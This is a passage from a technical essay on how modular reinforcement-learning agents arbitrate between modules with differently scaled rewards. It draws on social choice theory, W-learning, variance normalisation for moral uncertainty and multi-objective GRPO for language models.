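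Gupta and colleagues searched more widely, trying many combinations of reward scales on a racetrack, in a version of Bunny World and in the Atari game Qbert. They called a combination comparable if adding the modules' Q-values worked about as well as a single network trained on the whole task. To test incomparable rewards, they picked a combination because summing did badly on it, so that test also doesn't measure how common the problem is.

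They also explain why the exact scale may matter little in Bunny World. Their predator module assigns the same value to all actions that don't lead to immediate death, so the food module only has to break ties among those actions. Any fixed scaling that gives the predator module enough weight will work.

### The dispute over comparing people's utilities

Economists had a similar dispute over whether the well-being of different people can be compared. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) traces it back to Jeremy Bentham, who judged the interest of society by adding up its members' utilities, which are measures of their well-being. This approach dominated welfare economics until the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins and others argued that comparing the utilities of different people had no scientific basis. In 1938, Robbins wrote that every mind is inscrutable to every other mind and that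 "no common denominator of feelings is possible".

Economists then tried to use only each person's ranking of the options. From the 1940s, many relied on the Pareto comparison, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes everyone better off. The comparison cannot settle cases in which one person gains and another loses. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow looked for a more complete rule and instead proved that no rule based only on rankings could satisfy a short list of mild conditions.

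Simpkins and Isbell adapt Arrow's list into five conditions for an arbitrator. It must handle any set of modules, follow unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives, be scale-invariant and prevent any one module from always winning. Arrow did not need a separate condition on scale because rankings have no scale.

Robbins's first reason, that minds are inscrutable, doesn't apply to modules, because anyone with the source code can inspect a module's rewards. His second, that there is no common denominator, could still be true of modules with unrelated goals. Bhat and colleagues therefore need a basis for their conclusion other than inscrutability.

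Amartya Sen's own approach, in work from 1970, was to let a rule use numerical utilities while specifying which comparisons between them have meaning. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, defines the resulting classes by the transformations that leave all the meaningful information unchanged. With modules in place of people, the main ones are:

| Class | Harmless transformations | What the arbitrator can compare |
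|---|---|---|
| No comparability | Each module has its own a and b | Gaps within one module |
| Comparable units | All modules share a; each has its own b | Gaps in different modules |
| Full comparability | All modules share a and b | Gaps and levels in different modules |

Scale invariance is the condition for the first row. (Roberts also describes a version of no comparability that keeps only each person's ranking.) Summed-Q arbitration needs the comparability in the second row, and the cautious arbitrator from Section 2 needs that in the third because it also compares levels.

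A common unit alone doesn't justify equal weights. According to Roberts, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that if units are comparable but levels are not, the rules that satisfy the rest of Arrow's conditions are weighted sums. The weights are equal only if the rule must also treat everyone alike. Treating people alike is an attractive moral principle, but a designer has no similar duty to FindFood and AvoidWolf. The delivery robot's weights are equal because a dollar of revenue and a dollar of electricity change profit by the same amount.

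Even full comparability leaves out information that a designer might want. Suppose the arbitrator is indifferent between an action worth 10 to both modules and an action worth 8 to AvoidWolf and 14 to FindFood. Doubling all the values and subtracting 10 leaves the first action at 10 and 10 but changes the second to 6 and 18. A rule that uses only full comparability must remain indifferent between the two actions, as Roberts points out for people. A designer who would accept a small increase in danger for a meal, but not a large increase for several meals, needs a fixed reference point, such as a level of danger that is never acceptable.

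### Three meanings of "cannot be compared"

Roberts also distinguishes comparisons that are meaningless from comparisons that are meaningful but for which the information is unavailable. This distinction matters for modules, because the claim that their rewards are incomparable can mean any of three things:

- No exchange rate exists.
- An exchange rate exists, but nobody knows it.
- An exchange rate exists and someone could work it out, but the programmers did not calibrate the modules to it.

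If no exchange rate exists between modules' rewards, scale invariance is a requirement, because an arbitrator that reacts to relative scale would rely on a comparison with no right answer. Moral theories may be an example. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers an agent that divides its confidence among several theories and adds up their judgments, weighted by that confidence. If one theory uses "utils" and another uses "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight. The usual remedy is a common scale, but the paper suggests that utilitarianism and deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, may not have one. It proposes first adding up the theories that are comparable, then treating the total as one theory alongside the incomparable ones. A designer could do the same with modules, adding up the rewards of those that one team wrote for a shared goal and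 applying scale invariance only between teams.

If an exchange rate exists but is unknown, scale invariance is only a precaution. It prevents the arbitrator from relying on a wrong rate, but also from using a rough estimate. In two states from Section 2, the food is to the right and FindFood favours going right by 0.18. AvoidWolf favours going left by 1.35 in the first state, where the wolf is close, and by only 0.01 in the second, where it is far away. Suppose one unit of FindFood's reward is worth k units of AvoidWolf's. The bunny should then go left in the first state if k is below 7.5, and right in the second if k is above about 0.056. A designer who knows only that k is between 0.1 and 5 can therefore identify the correct action in both states, which a scale-invariant arbitrator limited to the current Q-values can't do.

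Sen counts this kind of partial comparability among the ideas that have concerned him most. Roberts argues that when the information is merely unavailable, there are ways to estimate it, and that estimates can overcome some of the limits on reasonable rules. A designer in this position has to choose between risking a bad estimate and accepting those limits.

If the programmers did not calibrate the modules, scale invariance is again a precaution, and converting the units is an alternative. Simpkins and Isbell's own experiment is an example. Their score sets the exchange rate between the modules' rewards, and dividing AvoidWolf's rewards by ten would restore it. They also describe incomparable reward scales as "an authoring error in existing MRL approaches", and a scale can be an error only if some other scale would have been right. But conversion may not always be enough. In Qbert, Gupta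 and colleagues found that summing rewards failed even with the scales they had selected as comparable. They attribute the failure to the sum's fixed weights, since a module's importance can change from state to state.

Simpkins and Isbell's case does not depend on module rewards being incomparable. Their arbitrator has a reward for the agent as a whole, so someone must be able to judge how a meal compares with an encounter with the wolf. Their case is strongest as an engineering argument. A designer may write the arbitrator before the modules are chosen, and so cannot rely on the modules' reward scales. It is then sensible to require that the arbitrator use module Q-values in a scale-invariant way, provided that information about the trade-offs comes from elsewhere.

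Where no exchange rate exists between modules, scale invariance is necessary but not sufficient. Dividing each module's Q-values by its largest gap, as in Section 2, makes arbitration scale invariant. But it also treats the most that is ever at stake for FindFood as equal to the most that is ever at stake for AvoidWolf, and nobody has justified that comparison either. Without any comparison between modules, the arbitrator can settle only the cases in which they agree, just as the Pareto comparison settles only the cases in which people agree. The bunny still has to move when the modules disagree, which is why Bhat and colleagues proposed treating arbitration as scheduling, with explicit trade-offs.

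## The view that reward scales should count

A scale-invariant arbitrator discards any knowledge the designer has about how much each module's reward is worth. This is the main argument for adding up the modules' Q-values, which Simpkins and Isbell say most modular algorithms do. Under one assumption about the rewards, the sum of the Q-values is the correct value of each action, and each module's scale is part of the agent's goal.

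### Why the sum can be exactly right

The assumption is that the agent as a whole has a reward, and that on every step this reward equals the sum of the modules' rewards. Fix any policy, and let rᵢ(t) be the reward that module i receives t steps from now. Then

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ rᵢ(t)] = Σᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t)] = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Here E is the average over chance events when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The middle step only changes the order of addition. It holds even when the same events affect several modules, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. All modules must use the same discount factor and estimate returns under the same policy.

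The equation holds for bad policies as well as good ones, so it doesn't show that the agent will find a good one. Russell and Zimdars show that the agent reaches the globally optimal policy if its modules learn by Sarsa, but not if they learn by Q-learning.

The reason is visible in the updates. If all modules use the same learning rate α, adding up their Sarsa updates gives

ΣQᵢ(s, a) ← ΣQᵢ(s, a) + α[Σrᵢ + γΣQᵢ(s′, a′) − ΣQᵢ(s, a)]

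This is the Sarsa update for a single learner whose reward is the total. The arbitrator picks the action with the largest sum, so the modular agent acts exactly as that single learner would. It also reaches the best policy under the same conditions, which include trying every action in every state repeatedly while gradually taking fewer random actions.

A module's Q-learning target would be right only if that module chose all later actions, but the arbitrator chooses them. The highest-valued action may differ between modules, and the agent can take only one action at a time.

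Suppose the delivery robot has one module for payments from Ann and another for payments from Bob, both in dollars. The robot can do a small job now that earns $6 from each of them, or it can drive to a junction, earning nothing on the way, and then do a $10 job for either Ann or Bob but not both. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning gives driving a value of 9 in each module. The total of 18 beats the small job's 12, so the robot drives to the junction, even though driving is really worth only 9 because the robot can collect just one payment there. If the robot would serve Ann at the junction, Sarsa gives driving a value of 9 in Ann's module and 0 in Bob's, so the robot correctly takes the small job.

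No choice of reward scales would fix the Q-learning version. Rescaling Ann's rewards multiplies her 6 and her 9 by the same factor, so driving still has the larger sum.

Small state tables also weaken the guarantee. FindFood tracks only the bunny and the food, but how soon the bunny eats depends on whether the arbitrator makes it run from the wolf. FindFood's table can store only an average over the wolf positions from training. That average is too high when the wolf blocks the way to the food and too low when the wolf is far away, so the sum is only approximately right. Russell and Zimdars say that reduced state spaces are enough "in some cases", and Sprague and Ballard present GM-Sarsa as a method for finding approximate solutions.

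### What an invariant arbitrator would discard

Suppose the delivery robot's fast route brings in $12 of payments and uses $3 of electricity, while its slow route brings in $10 and uses $2. The fast route earns $9 and the slow one $8. If electricity becomes ten times as expensive, the fast route loses $18 and the slow one loses $10, so the robot should switch to the slow route.

The only difference between the two cases is that the electricity module's Q-values are ten times larger in the second. Any scale-invariant arbitrator that works from the Q-values alone must choose the same route in both, so it is wrong in one of them. Scale invariance is therefore a defect when the rewards really do add up.

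### Humphrys's rules

Some arbitration rules use reward scale without summing the modules' values. Humphrys (1997), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, compared several, including two that pick a winning module and take its best action. W=Q picks the module with the largest single Q-value, and W-learning picks, roughly, the module that would lose most if overruled.

In W-learning, each module has a number W for each state. When another module's action wins, the overruled module compares the return it expected from its own best action with what it got, and moves W towards the difference:

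W(s) ← (1 − α)W(s) + α[Q(s, a*) − (r + γ max Q(s′, b))]

Here a* is the module's own best action, r and s′ are the reward and state that followed the winner's action, and the maximum is over all actions b. The module with the largest W wins the next time the agent is in that state. The winner's W stays fixed. If it were updated too, it would shrink towards zero until another module took over, and control would keep switching between modules.

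If all modules choose from the same actions, the arbitrator can calculate the losses directly from the Q-values. Humphrys calls this version negotiated W-learning. It starts with a random module as leader and replaces it whenever another module's loss is larger than the leader's W.

The winner can depend on which module starts in the lead. Suppose A loses 3 if B wins, B loses 9 if C wins, and no other combination causes a loss. If B starts in the lead, A overtakes it and stays there. If C starts in the lead, B overtakes it with a W of 9 and stays there, because A's loss is only 3. The module with the largest possible loss doesn't always win.

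Humphrys gives an example in which the two rules disagree. The module names here are added for illustration:

| Action | Vacuum | Recharge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Detour | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

W=Q goes straight on because 1.1 is the largest value in the table. W-learning takes the detour, since going straight on would cost Recharge 0.9 while the detour costs Vacuum only 0.1. Summing also takes the detour. Changing the scales has these effects:

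| Change to the Q-values | W=Q | W-learning | Summed Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Straight on | Detour | Detour |
| Add 0.3 to Recharge | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Multiply Recharge by 2 | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Multiply Vacuum by 10 | Straight on | Straight on | Straight on |
| Multiply both by 10 | Straight on | Detour | Detour |

None of the three rules is scale-invariant, because multiplying one module's values by a constant can change the action each rule chooses. Under W=Q, adding a constant to one module's values can also change the choice, so the modules need a shared zero point as well as a shared unit. Added constants don't affect W-learning, where each loss is a difference between two values from the same module, and they don't affect summing either. Multiplying every module's values by the same constant doesn't change the choice under any of the three rules.

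With only two modules and two actions, W-learning and summing always pick the same action, apart from ties, because both pick the one preferred by the module with the larger gap between its two values. With more modules they can differ. In another of Humphrys's examples, one module gives two actions values of 10 and 0, while six others each give them 3 and 5. The sums are 28 and 30, so summing picks the second action. W-learning picks the first, because the one module would lose 10 if its preferred action weren't taken, while each of the others would lose only 2.

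Humphrys prefers the first action because, he argues, the outvoted module may never get another chance at its goal, and the agent would lose that module's future contribution. But a correct Q-value already includes future rewards, so the module's 0 for the second action covers everything it would earn afterwards. If the agent's reward is the sum of its modules' rewards, the second action is better, with 30 against 28. His objection holds only if the Q-values are wrong, which they may well be in his system, since his modules learn by Q-learning. He did not test summing.

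### Reward size as a setting

Humphrys treats reward size as a way to make a module stronger or weaker. His simulated ant has to carry food to a nest while avoiding a predator, and has one module each for food, the nest and the predator. In the best food-gathering ant he found, the predator module received 0.17 for shaking off the predator and won about 16% of the states. In the best predator-avoiding ant it received 1.23 and won 49%. The rewards for food and for reaching the nest were nearly the same in both ants.

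He also considered measuring a module's loss in standard deviations of its Q-values, which would cancel any multiplier. He rejected this because it would leave the designer no easy way to strengthen or weaken a module. He thought requiring a common scale was no real restriction, since someone has to adjust the rewards relative to one another anyway.

For a larger test, he used a simulated house robot that vacuums, keeps out of the family's way, watches strangers and puts out fires. It had eight modules. He searched for good reward sizes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates, using 60 candidates over 30 generations. Each candidate's fitness was its score over 20,000 steps. The score included 1 point for picking up dirt and 5 for putting out a fire, with smaller penalties while a fire burned. The best robots found were:

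| Rule | Score per 100 steps | Reward for dirt | Reward for fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| W=Q | 15.3 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| W-learning, W from partial states | 13.4 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| W-learning, W from full states | 14.9 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 | 0.87 | 0.34 |

A single Q-learner trained on the whole score reached only 6.3. It had to use neural networks because its table would have been too large, so the comparison doesn't show that modular agents beat an ideal single learner.

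The best reward sizes did not match the relative point values in the score. Putting out a fire earns five times as many points as picking up dirt, but the best robot overall had a fire reward less than half its dirt reward. The search was coarse and other combinations may have scored nearly as well, so the exact figures don't mean much. Still, under these rules a module's reward size mainly determines which conflicts it wins, and the best size depends on the rule and on the other modules. Under summing, a reward's size represents how much an event is worth. These two uses of scale need different defences, and Humphrys's results support only the use of scale as a parameter to tune.

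Tuning also has limits. Suppose the house robot reaches a second state where the two modules' values are swapped, so that Recharge gives 1.1 to going straight on and 1.0 to the detour, while Vacuum gives 0 and 0.9. The detour has the larger sum in both states. W=Q would take it in both only if Recharge's multiplier were more than 1.22 times Vacuum's in the first state and less than 0.82 times Vacuum's in the second, which is impossible with a fixed pair of multipliers. W-learning and summing take the detour in both states without any adjustment.

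W=Q nevertheless beat both versions of W-learning that had to learn their W-values. Humphrys attributes this to the rarity of such conflicts in the house. Most actions were movements, and a small change of direction usually made little difference to a module.

### Weighting modules by how much their values vary

A later rule measures how much the choice of action matters for a module without calculating what the module would lose if a particular rival chose instead. *Global Policy Construction in Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Song and Ballard, 2015) weights each module by the standard deviation of its Q-values across the actions in the current state, so a module whose Q-values are nearly equal gets a small weight. The arbitrator either takes the best action of the module with the largest weight or takes a weighted vote among all the modules.

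Adding a constant to a module's Q-values leaves their standard deviation unchanged, but multiplying them by ten makes it ten times larger. These rules, like W-learning, are therefore affected when each module's Q-values are multiplied by a different number. Zhang and colleagues use the standard deviation itself as the weight, whereas Humphrys considered and rejected dividing by it, which cancels the scale.

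In their test, an agent on a 9 by 9 grid collected prizes while avoiding obstacles and a predator, with a separate module for every object. They set the rewards by hand at 10 for a prize, −10 for an obstacle and −100 for the predator.

Suppose a prize is directly north of the agent and an obstacle directly south. The obstacle module has a discount factor of 0, so its values are −10 for south and 0 for the other directions, and its weight is 4.33. The prize module has a discount factor of 0.7. If it has learned the shortest route and predicts no reward after the prize, its values are 10 for north and 4.9 for the other directions, which gives a weight of 2.21. The obstacle module wins, but it values north, east and west equally, so the agent may walk away from the prize. If the obstacle's penalty were 5 instead of 10, the obstacle module's weight would drop to 2.17 and the agent would take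 the prize. Summing the modules' values would send the agent north in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues also tested plain summing, and all three methods succeeded more often and in fewer steps than either a random agent or one that looked only one step ahead. They did not include a scale-invariant rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether the hand-set scales helped. They also trained the modules in advance and gave the three types different discount factors, so the summed Q-values don't equal the value of any single discounted total, and the experiment doesn't test the exact sum.

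### A recent system that doesn't add Q-values

Not every recent modular design uses scale. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, Shtossel and Kaminka (2026) simulated robots that collect items and learn how to respond when another robot comes too close. Each robot has a separate learner for each of its eight range sensors. This reduces the number of states to store from 256 to 16, which matters on robots with a few kilobytes of memory.

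Each learner recommends one of eight directions. A fixed procedure called the council turns the recommendations into probabilities and draws a direction at random. It is also supposed to give some weight to neighbouring directions, so that compromises are possible. With the published setting, a standard deviation of 2 for directions 45 degrees apart, that weight is practically zero, so the council amounts to picking one of the eight learners at random and following it.

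The council never receives Q-values, so changing their scale can't affect how it combines a given set of recommendations. Scale could still affect learning, because the learners choose actions partly by adding an exploration bonus to their estimates. But all eight learners receive the same reward, so there are no separate units to reconcile.

Russell and Zimdars claim that reporting Q-values has advantages over recommending actions. One advantage is that summing Q-values can select a compromise. If one module gives three actions values of 1, 0.9 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.9 and 1, the middle action has the largest sum, but neither module would recommend it. Shtossel and Kaminka did not compare the council with summing. Their robots roughly matched a standard collision-avoidance procedure when there was one home base, but had trouble keeping up with it when there were two. They suspect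 that the second base made the learners' states ambiguous, and that the council's random draw then made the robots behave inconsistently.

### Calibration as part of the specification

When strangers write FindFood and AvoidWolf, the derivation still works, but it gives the value of a total that nobody chose.

A defender of summing can reply that the agent's designer should choose how to total the modules' rewards. The designer can give each module a weight wᵢ and define the agent's reward as Σwᵢrᵢ. By the same derivation, the correct value of an action is then ΣwᵢQᵢ. With the original rewards, equal weights make one encounter with the wolf as bad as one missed meal. If the designer thinks an encounter is as bad as 20 missed meals, AvoidWolf's weight should be 20 times FindFood's.

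On this view, calibrating the modules is part of specifying the agent's purpose, so an agent with mismatched rewards has the wrong specification. This would explain the drop in performance that Simpkins found with such rewards.

Fixed weights also allow a module's importance to change between states. Humphrys describes a creature whose feeding module gets a larger reward for eating when the creature is very hungry, and whose cleaning module gets a larger reward for cleaning when the creature is very dirty. The feeding module can then win whenever the creature is hungry, while the cleaning module wins when the creature is very dirty and not hungry. The designer has to include hunger in the feeding module's state, but doesn't need to change any weights while the creature is running.

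Finding the right weights is difficult. Humphrys notes that rewards with many levels are hard to design, because an agent may accept a penalty now for a larger reward later, so a penalty that looks big enough may not prevent the behaviour. He tested around 1,800 combinations for each rule and needed a score for the whole robot to compare them. He suggests that a designer without such a score could raise a module's reward until the module begins to win the states it needs, but this works only if the designer can watch the finished agent.

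The reply therefore justifies using an exchange rate, but the rate doesn't have to be in the modules' rewards. A designer could first rescale each module's Q-values to a standard range and then apply weights stored in the arbitrator. This arbitrator would be scale-invariant and would still let Humphrys control each module's strength. But its weights would apply to the standard range, not to meals or encounters with the wolf. If the range came from a module's largest gap, making the worst outcome worse would shrink that module's other gaps after rescaling, and the designer would have to set the weight again.

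## The view that intensity can be kept once units are removed

An arbitrator can cancel every module's units and still use how strongly each module prefers one action to another. It does this by dividing the gaps between a module's Q-values by a quantity computed from those same Q-values, such as their range. Designers who favor this approach accept that reward units are arbitrary but think rankings alone discard too much information. They still have to decide when preferences in different modules count as equally strong, and most of the dispute is about that decision.

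### Rules that cancel the units

Range normalisation puts each module's Q-values on the 0-to-1 scale from Section 2:

Nᵢ(a) = (Qᵢ(a) − min Qᵢ) / (max Qᵢ − min Qᵢ)

The arbitrator adds up the Nᵢ and takes the action with the largest total. To prove invariance, replace Qᵢ by kQᵢ + b, where k is positive. The numerator becomes kQᵢ(a) + b − (k min Qᵢ + b) = k(Qᵢ(a) − min Qᵢ), and the denominator becomes k(max Qᵢ − min Qᵢ). The constant b drops out and k cancels, so every total stays the same. (A module that values all actions equally would cause a division by zero. It has no preference, so the arbitrator can leave it out.)

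This rule uses more than each module's ranking of the actions. Suppose one module gives three actions 1, 0.9 and 0, and another gives them 0, 9 and 10. After normalisation, the middle action totals 1.8 and the other two total 1 each, so the arbitrator picks the compromise. If the middle values were 0.1 and 1 instead, both rankings would be unchanged, but the middle action would total only 0.2 and lose. The rule treats the difference in value between the best and worst actions as equal across modules.

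Variance normalisation uses the mean μᵢ and the standard deviation σᵢ of a module's Q-values across the actions:

Zᵢ(a) = (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Replacing Qᵢ by kQᵢ + b changes the mean to kμᵢ + b and the standard deviation to kσᵢ, so b and k cancel as before. Here the modules have equal standard deviations instead of equal ranges.

The Nash bargaining solution, from the mathematician John Nash's work on how two parties divide a gain, multiplies instead of adding. Each module has a disagreement value dᵢ, which is what it gets if the modules reach no agreement. Among the actions that leave no module below its disagreement value, the arbitrator picks the one with the largest product of gains:

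(Q₁(a) − d₁) × (Q₂(a) − d₂) × … × (Qₙ(a) − dₙ)

If Qᵢ becomes kᵢQᵢ + bᵢ, then dᵢ must become kᵢdᵢ + bᵢ. Each gain is then kᵢ times as large, which multiplies every action's product by the same positive number, k₁k₂…kₙ. The same action therefore still has the largest product.

In the bunny example from Section 2, FindFood's Q-values are 0.8 for right and 0.62 for left, and AvoidWolf's are −0.4 and 0.95. With invented disagreement values of 0.5 for FindFood and −1.0 for AvoidWolf, the product of the two modules' gains over those values is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for right and 0.12 × 1.95 = 0.234 for left, so the bunny goes left, away from the wolf. If someone adds 10 to AvoidWolf's Q-values but not to its disagreement value, the products become 3.18 for right and 1.434 for left, and the bunny goes right, toward the wolf.

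The product gives equal weight to equal proportional changes in the modules' gains. Going right instead of left multiplies FindFood's gain by 2.5 but divides AvoidWolf's by 3.25, so the product favours left. Because gains are measured from the disagreement values, the rule depends heavily on them. If each module's disagreement value is its lowest Q-value in the state, both actions have a product of zero. An arbitrator that can also choose at random would then go right with the probability p that maximises 0.18p × 1.35(1 − p). That probability is one half whatever the gaps are, so the bunny is as likely to go right as left even when the wolf is beside it.

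*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on combining the utility functions of different moral theories, classifies Nash bargaining as a "collective" normalisation. Range and variance normalisation are individual normalisations, where a module's scaling factor depends only on its own values. Under Nash bargaining, FindFood's influence also depends on how much AvoidWolf could gain.

### One state at a time, or all states at once

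An arbitrator can normalise with statistics from the current state or from all states together. This choice matters more than whether it uses the range or the variance. Suppose two states are equally common and FindFood favours going right by 0.18 in both. AvoidWolf favours going left by 1.35 when the wolf is near and by 0.02 when it is far away. The 0.02 and the equal frequency of the states are invented.

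AvoidWolf's average gap is (1.35 + 0.02)/2 = 0.685. Dividing its gaps by this average gives 1.97 near the wolf and 0.03 far away. FindFood's gap is 0.18 in both states, so dividing by its average gives 1 in both. The bunny flees when the wolf is near, since 1.97 is more than 1, and eats when the wolf is far away. The original scales make no difference, as with division by the largest gap in Section 2.

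| Divide each module's gap by | AvoidWolf, near | AvoidWolf, far | FindFood, both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its average gap over both states | 1.97 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Its root-mean-square gap over both states | 1.41 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Its largest gap over both states | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Its gap in the current state | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Normalising within each state, as in the last row, produces a tie both times because it removes the size of the gap when there are only two actions.

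Normalising once over all states amounts to summing with an exchange rate that the arbitrator calculates. In the first row, one unit of FindFood's reward counts as much as 0.685/0.18 = 3.8 units of AvoidWolf's. Normalising within each state sets a new exchange rate in every state. The rate is 7.5 near the wolf and 0.11 far away. An agent that does this isn't maximising any fixed weighted total of its modules' rewards.

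Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study the same choice for moral theories. They prefer "broad" normalisation, which is done across all decisions, to "narrow" normalisation, which is done within one decision. One reason is that a lie may be a minor matter for utilitarianism but a serious one for Kant's ethics, and narrow methods can't represent this.

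Their other reason is that narrow methods can produce cyclic choices. Suppose we weight each theory by its credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Theory R has a credence of 0.4 and ranks three options C, B, A from best to worst. Theories S and T have credences of 0.3 each; S ranks the options A, C, B, and T ranks them B, A, C. Given only two options, every narrow method selects the one with more total credence behind it. It therefore selects B over A with a credence of 0.7, C over B with 0.7, and A over C with 0.6.

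Broad methods need more information, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that a person will rarely know how the stakes in one decision compare with those in every other. They reply that they are defining the right choice, not giving people a procedure. The information is easier to get in a program, where an arbitrator only has to keep a running average of each module's gaps. That average is unreliable early in training, when the Q-values are still wrong and the agent has visited few states.

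### Moral theories as modules

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman built a broad variance rule into a learning agent in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, which treats each moral theory as a module with its own reward. Their arbitrator selects the action with the largest value of

Σ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

where Cᵢ is the agent's credence in theory i. The mean μᵢ(s) is over the actions in the current state. The variance σᵢ² is the average, over the states the agent visits, of the variance of the theory's Q-values across actions. The constant ε, 0.000001 in their experiments, prevents division by zero. It also makes the invariance slightly inexact. A theory whose two actions always differ by 0.001 would have a variance of 0.00000025, and ε would cut its influence by more than half.

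Variance voting has been tested on grid-world versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent stands on a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −X. Deontology, which here counts only harm that the agent causes, scores them at −1 and 0. With equal credences and five people on the track, the credence-weighted sum is −1 for diverting and −2.5 for doing nothing, so the agent diverts. Multiplying deontology's scores by ten lowers the sum for diverting to −5.5, so the agent does nothing. In the experiment, the same multiplication strongly affected the credence-weighted sum but did not change the outcome of variance voting.

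A version with three options shows how the rule reaches a compromise:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

When six people are on the track, the two theories have equal credence and the statistics come from this decision alone, the normalised totals are −0.45 for pushing, 0.86 for diverting and −0.41 for doing nothing. Diverting has the highest total even though neither theory ranks it first. The trained agent also diverted the trolley when the credences were similar.

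Ecoffet and Lehman compared this with "Nash voting", which is named after Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining product. Each theory has a fixed budget of votes for an episode and learns to cast them to maximise its own return. Rescaling a theory's rewards doesn't change which votes are best for it, so this rule is also scale-invariant. But both theories put all their votes on the action they ranked highest, however slight the preference. In the first problem, the agent followed the theory with more credence whatever the value of X, and in the second it almost never chose the compromise. When one budget covered two trolley problems, the theories saved some votes for a decision that might matter more, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

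The budget also gives a reason to average the variance over states. Suppose a theory's votes must be its Q-values after subtracting one number and dividing by another, and each vote uses an amount of the budget equal to its square. If the sequence of states is fixed, subtracting the mean Q-value in each state uses the least budget. Dividing by the square root of the theory's average variance, as in the rule above, then uses the whole budget.

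In practice the sequence of states isn't fixed, because the votes determine where the agent goes. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which learning never settles. At the start, module A prefers one branch by 100 points and module B prefers the other by 100. On B's branch, the next choice involves a gap of 4 for A and 20 for B. If the agent takes B's branch, A has an average variance of 1,252 and B has 1,300. A's smaller divisor lets it outvote B, so the agent switches to A's branch. There the numbers are reversed, so B wins the next vote and the agent switches back. Ecoffet and Lehman saw no such failure in their tests, but those used small grids and one training run per variant.

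### Objectives in robot control

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, removed units in a different way. Their robots have one policy and several objectives, each with its own Q-values. Instead of weighting the rewards, the designer limits how much each objective may change the policy in one update. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. For objective k, the method first builds an improved policy

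qₖ(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(Qₖ(s, a)/ηₖ)

where π is the current policy. The program sets the temperature ηₖ so that the average divergence between qₖ and π over states meets the objective's limit εₖ. It then trains one new policy to fit all the improved ones.

Multiplying Qₖ by ten also multiplies the temperature ηₖ that the program computes by ten, so the ratio Qₖ/ηₖ doesn't change. Adding a constant to Qₖ multiplies every exp term in a state by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Equal limits therefore let each objective change the policy by up to the same average amount. Because each objective has one temperature for all states, it still has more influence in states where its action values differ more.

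Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared their method with a weighted sum in a test with three actions. One action was best for the first objective, another was best for the second, and the third was a compromise. With the original rewards, the two approaches found similar policies. The researchers then multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20. The policies from their method stayed the same, but a sum with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, meant to favour the second objective, now had effective weights of 2 and 0.9 and favoured the first.

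In a harder task, a simulated humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. The researchers trained many policies with different preferences and compared the methods by hypervolume, a measure that grows when the policies offer better trade-offs. Their method's hypervolume was 18% larger than the weighted sum's on the original scale, and 2.7 times as large when they multiplied the energy penalty by ten. The second gap arose mainly because the researchers did not adjust the weighted sum to the new scale, since dividing the penalty's weight by ten would have undone the change.

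The weighted sum had the larger hypervolume (3.86 against 3.41, in millionths) in one task, where a humanoid imitated recorded human movement and the five objectives mostly agreed. The researchers reply that the weighted sum's extra policies gave one objective far too much or too little priority. They could train each method only a handful of times, so both results are uncertain.

### Several rewards for one language model

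More recently, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, has used the same idea. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and a reward function scores each of them. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines whether training makes that response more or less likely. The prompt corresponds to a state, the responses to actions, and the scores to Q-values in a task that ends after one step.

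When there are several rewards, researchers usually add them up and then normalise the total. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) instead normalise each reward within the group and then add up the results, which is variance normalisation within each state. They prove that this keeps the same ordering of responses under any positive affine transformation of each reward, and that GRPO doesn't.

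A reward's standard deviation shows how strongly it affects the total. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the GRPO advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26 ≈ 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

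In one experiment, a small Llama model learned to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other readability, and the readability scores varied more. Another language model then judged the translations against those from before this training:

| Method | Accuracy | Readability | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Add, then normalise (GRPO) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
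| Normalise, then add (MO-GRPO) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO taught the model to avoid difficult Japanese words, to the point where it sometimes answered in English. The same thing happened with Chinese. The share of outputs in other languages rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO and fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

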